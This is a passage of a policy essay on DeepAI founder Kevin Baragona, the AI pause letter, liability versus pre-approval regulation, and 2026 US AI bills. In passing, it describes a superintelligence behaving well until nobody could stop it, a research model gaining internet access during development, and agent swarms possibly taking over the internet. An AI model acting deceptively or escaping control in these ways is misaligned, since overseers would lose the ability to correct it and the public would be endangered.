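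The scheme also depends on small accidents coming first, and a superintelligence might behave well until nobody could stop it. Weil concedes that companies might work hard to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger one. Judges would still have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and specialists disagree enormously about that probability. Liability could make developers more careful, but it seems too weak to be the main protection against the danger Baragona described.

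### Approval and liability in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had made proposals of both kinds. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER, the three they consider most serious. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What it would do | When it applies |
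|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Require approval for each advanced model | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Set safety standards, put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable | Before internal use or release, and after harm |
| FRONTIER Act | Use independent evaluators, with no binding federal safety standards | Before harm |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Make government testing compulsory | Before release |
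| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers keep the ability to throttle or shut down their systems | Before harm |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers | After harm |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under civil and criminal law | After harm |

The Hawley–Murphy bill (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*) is the closest to Baragona's policy because it attaches criminal penalties to one specific harm. The CLAIM Act (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) is closer to Weil's approach.

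The Trump administration has leaned the same way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Legal experts told her that existing law may be too weak, and that few precedents show whether the developer or the user should pay. That uncertainty matters a great deal for deterrence, because a company that expects its customers to be held liable has less reason to be careful.

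In practice, the same administration has also used a kind of prior approval. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI limited the initial launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request, and received approval for a broad release in July 2026.

Approval at release would come too late to prevent some losses of control, because a model can escape while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and paused work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. The SAFE AI Act addresses this risk better than a release licence does, because evaluators would test models before companies used them internally.

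The proposal is also the nearest thing in Congress to the pause letter. Regulators could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. Most of these powers would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The liability rules would apply alongside these powers, and Rep. Sara Jacobs' office also promised civil penalties in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). So governments can both punish harms and check models in advance, although Baragona's policy implied that they had to choose.

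The Future of Life Institute still wants much more than Baragona did. It signed ARI (2026), a September letter in which Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

Baragona's complaint that the parties can't work together now looks half right. The Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote his liability bill with a Democrat, Chris Murphy, and his testing bill with another, Richard Blumenthal, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A Democrat and a Republican also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Passing the bills has been harder. Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote in September 2026, as Solender (2026) reported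 in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The same day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for voting on Hawley's bill, Kennedy's or Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. In early December, none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared was law.

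## Running an AI company while warning about AI

Baragona told Fox News that he was "a little bit conflicted" and that he loved AI for what it could do for people but couldn't ignore the possible downsides. Creative Bloq asked him whether it was contradictory for the head of an AI company to sign the pause letter. He exclaimed that DeepAI was "my only livelihood" but said AI was developing too fast. His need for income explains why he kept the company going, but it doesn't show that he was right to, since people also earn a living from things they ought to give up.

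### The benefits he expects

AI art first drew Baragona to the field. He told Creative Bloq that children love it, and that artists who are stuck use DeepAI to come up with 30 ideas quickly and then make something better. He told Fox News that in an ideal future AI would supplement human activity without overtaking it, and gave DeepAI's "creativity boost" as an example. He has also said that he wants to bring AI to people who don't have computers. He told iTnews that AI as a whole would most likely be "really good for all of our lives".

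Most of what Baragona likes about DeepAI needs nothing smarter than the models of 2023. An artist can get 30 rough ideas without anyone building a superintelligence, so he can sell such tools and want the leading laboratories to stop without contradicting himself. The larger benefits are harder to reconcile with his fears, because an economic boom bigger than the internet's, or a surge of new inventions, would probably require the much more capable AI he is afraid of. He has never said how much of that gain he would give up for safety.

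### DeepAI as a deployer

DeepAI is mainly a deployer, meaning it offers AI models to users whether or not it trained them. Baragona told Unite.AI that the company uses both internal and outside language models, which he did not name, and that it might one day build its own. The internal models may therefore be adapted from other developers' work.

He was more specific with Creative Bloq about images. DeepAI had used open-source data sets to fine-tune its own models and also hosted Stable Diffusion, a free image model from the London company Stability AI. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further after it has learned from a huge amount of data, for example to produce a particular style of picture.

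None of this came close to the training the pause letter covered. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, put the computing cost of Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, and fine-tuning such a model costs far less. A company as small as DeepAI was not going to overtake GPT-4 within six months, so Baragona could sign the letter and keep running DeepAI without breaking any rule he wanted others to follow.

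His remark that "someone should stop the AI industry" is harder to defend, because DeepAI is part of that industry. The best reply is that he wanted someone to stop every company. A fisherman can vote for a quota because the stock is collapsing and keep fishing until it takes effect, since other boats would take his share if he stopped. Similarly, if DeepAI had closed in 2023, its users could have switched immediately to another free image generator or chatbot, and Baragona would have lost his income without slowing anyone down.

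### Money for the race

When a deployer pays for access to another company's model, it helps fund that company's next one. A deployer that can switch suppliers also rewards whichever laboratory currently has the best model, which adds to the competitive pressure Baragona warned about.

How far this applies to DeepAI depends on which models it uses. Stable Diffusion was free to download, so DeepAI could host it without paying Stability AI. If the outside language models are also free, DeepAI may pay the leading laboratories nothing. If it pays OpenAI or a rival for each chatbot answer, part of every $9.99 subscription helps fund the race.

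Even then, the sums would be small. A million dollars a year in fees would be one ten-thousandth of the $10 billion that Microsoft reportedly agreed to invest in OpenAI in January 2023. But almost every customer's fees are small by comparison, and investors put in billions because they expect many customers to pay. Baragona also bears a little more responsibility than an ordinary customer because he brings in others. The criticism is fair but minor for a company of DeepAI's size.

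### Warnings as advertising

Warning that a technology is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. When the letter came out, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that it fuelled hype, and that he suspected it would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) also quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who thought the real risks were ones such as concentrated power and damage to the information ecosystem. The Future of Life Institute replied that existing systems were already quite general and that many laboratories were openly trying to build AGI. That is a reason to think the warning is true, but it doesn't rule out that the warning also promotes the technology.

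The evidence that Baragona wanted publicity more than a pause is circumstantial. DeepAI put out a press release within weeks of the letter, and later supplied Fox News with a picture of its home page for the article that repeated the company's claim to have been first. Baragona also promotes himself to journalists on Qwoted as someone passionate about "the promise and challenges of AI". No messages have come to light in which he planned to use the letter for publicity, nor have any advertisements that used the danger as a selling point or private remarks dismissing it.

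All this shows that he wants press coverage, as most founders of small companies do, but not that he invented the fear. The warnings were also poor advertising for DeepAI, because they made frontier models sound powerful, while Creative Bloq wrote that DeepAI's own generator didn't seem to follow instructions strictly. His signature alone would have attracted little notice, since the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives among the signatories.

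He could have had a different commercial motive, since a pause would have held larger rivals at the level of GPT-4 for six months while DeepAI carried on. But it would also have delayed better models that DeepAI might have used, so it is unclear whether the company would have benefited overall.

### Deepfakes and DeepAI's terms

Baragona wants governments to treat deepfakes of politicians as a major crime, yet he sells tools for making realistic pictures. In 2023, DeepAI's pictures were arguably not realistic enough to fool many people, but he told Creative Bloq that the company would probably make them gradually more photorealistic. In the same interview, he called the difficulty of telling real from fake "really troubling". By September 2026, the page for DeepAI's *AI Image Generator* advertised a photorealistic style with no sign-up, and paying subscribers could make images at up to 4K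 resolution. DeepAI also offers a detector that helps people spot AI-made images, but its "AI humanizer" typically rewrites AI text so that it passes for a person's.

His best defence is that DeepAI forbids the misuse he worries about. DeepAI's *Terms of Service*, last updated in September 2025, bans impersonation, sexually explicit content and depictions of people that are "false, misleading, or deceptive". It also bans all election-related content. On paper, the election ban is stricter than the law against deception he seems to have had in mind, because it would rule out even an obvious cartoon of a candidate.

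Enforcement is less strict. DeepAI disclaims any duty to monitor what users make and enforces the rules at its own discretion. If someone sues the company over a user's content, the user has to cover the company's losses. Many websites have similar clauses, so these are not evidence of indifference, and DeepAI may well block some requests. But suspending a user does little if that person never needed an account. Anonymous use also makes it harder for police to trace a forger, and Baragona's policy of punishing specific harms depends on tracing the people responsible. DeepAI could help by requiring an account for photorealistic pictures of people, though it would lose some visitors.

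Baragona's policy of punishing whoever makes a deepfake also suits his business, though he may favour it only because he distrusts politicians. It puts most of the burden on users, whereas a rule about the tools themselves would put more of it on companies like DeepAI.

DeepAI has not been named in any widely reported deepfake case. That is only mildly reassuring, since people who spread fakes rarely disclose which tool they used. Misuse of Stable Diffusion, which DeepAI hosted, is well documented. Fortune (2023) reported that producers of child sexual abuse images favoured it, and that companies with closed models appeared better at blocking such misuse. People can download Stable Diffusion and run it without safeguards, but DeepAI controls what its hosted copy generates. Hosting the model is therefore defensible if the company filters requests and results well.

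### Other people who signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people: the first hundred with public addresses and nearly all the early ones with links to MIT. Of these, 37 contributed, and the students spoke with 21 signatories personally. They wrote up the results for a university course in *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) and published a short version in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. The sample is small and, as they admit, biased. We can't infer Baragona's views from it, but the answers show that a signature reveals little about the signer's beliefs.

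Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause, and most were not mainly worried about extinction. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Many wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public, and some hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious. Baragona's fear for humanity was therefore less common among early signatories than his view of the letter as symbolic.

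Some of them also wanted AI companies to carry on. Alessandro Perilli, who headed a British research and development firm, didn't want OpenAI to stop its work, but wanted outsiders to be able to scrutinise how companies train their models. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, shared Baragona's fear but drew a much stricter conclusion. He thought that nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to pursue powerful AI. By that standard, Baragona's wish for the technology to develop "as freely as possible" conflicts with his fear far more than running an image site does.

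Mostaque is a closer comparison, because he too signed while running a company known for image generation. In May 2023 he told the BBC that in the worst case AI spreads and "basically controls humanity" (Mollman, 2023, *A.I. ‘controls humanity’ in the worst-case scenario*). That same week Stability AI released a text-to-animation tool. It was also trying to raise money at a valuation of $4 billion, four times its valuation the previous October. Mostaque had far more influence than Baragona over how the technology developed, because Stability AI built models that others, including DeepAI, used.

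Mostaque defended his work by arguing that when anyone can examine a model, people don't have to trust its developer and can criticise any mistakes. That is a good answer to worries about secrecy, but it doesn't address his own worst case well, because a model that anyone can download spreads more easily. However, an image generator was not going to take over the world, and the pause letter didn't cover it or DeepAI.

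The two men also shared a copyright problem. Getty Images was suing Stability AI, which had trained Stable Diffusion on pictures from the internet. Baragona told Creative Bloq that it was "not good" that many image generators had learned from "sort of stolen data", but he still hosted Stable Diffusion. He argued that its images were fuzzier than the originals, so it couldn't reproduce an artist's work exactly.

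### The defence of the frontier laboratories

Anthropic and other frontier laboratories have a more ambitious defence. They argue that powerful AI is probably coming whoever builds it, so careful developers should be at the front, where they can study the most capable models, influence how the rest of the industry behaves, and advise governments from experience. But each new careful laboratory is also another competitor. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they were worried about Google, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

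By September 2026 the heads of both companies were calling for slower development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to AP's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Altman wanted companies to start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. Both men were accused of much the same inconsistency as Baragona had been in 2023. The accusation carries more weight against them because, unlike Baragona then, they run companies that train frontier models and can slow that training.

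In his interviews with Creative Bloq, Fox News, Unite.AI and Digital Nation, Baragona defends DeepAI as something people enjoy and as his only source of income, without claiming that it makes superintelligence safer. He doesn't use the laboratories' defence, which would hardly fit DeepAI because it is not at the frontier of AI development and is not known for safety research. Nor does he make the smaller argument that a careful image site is better than a careless one.
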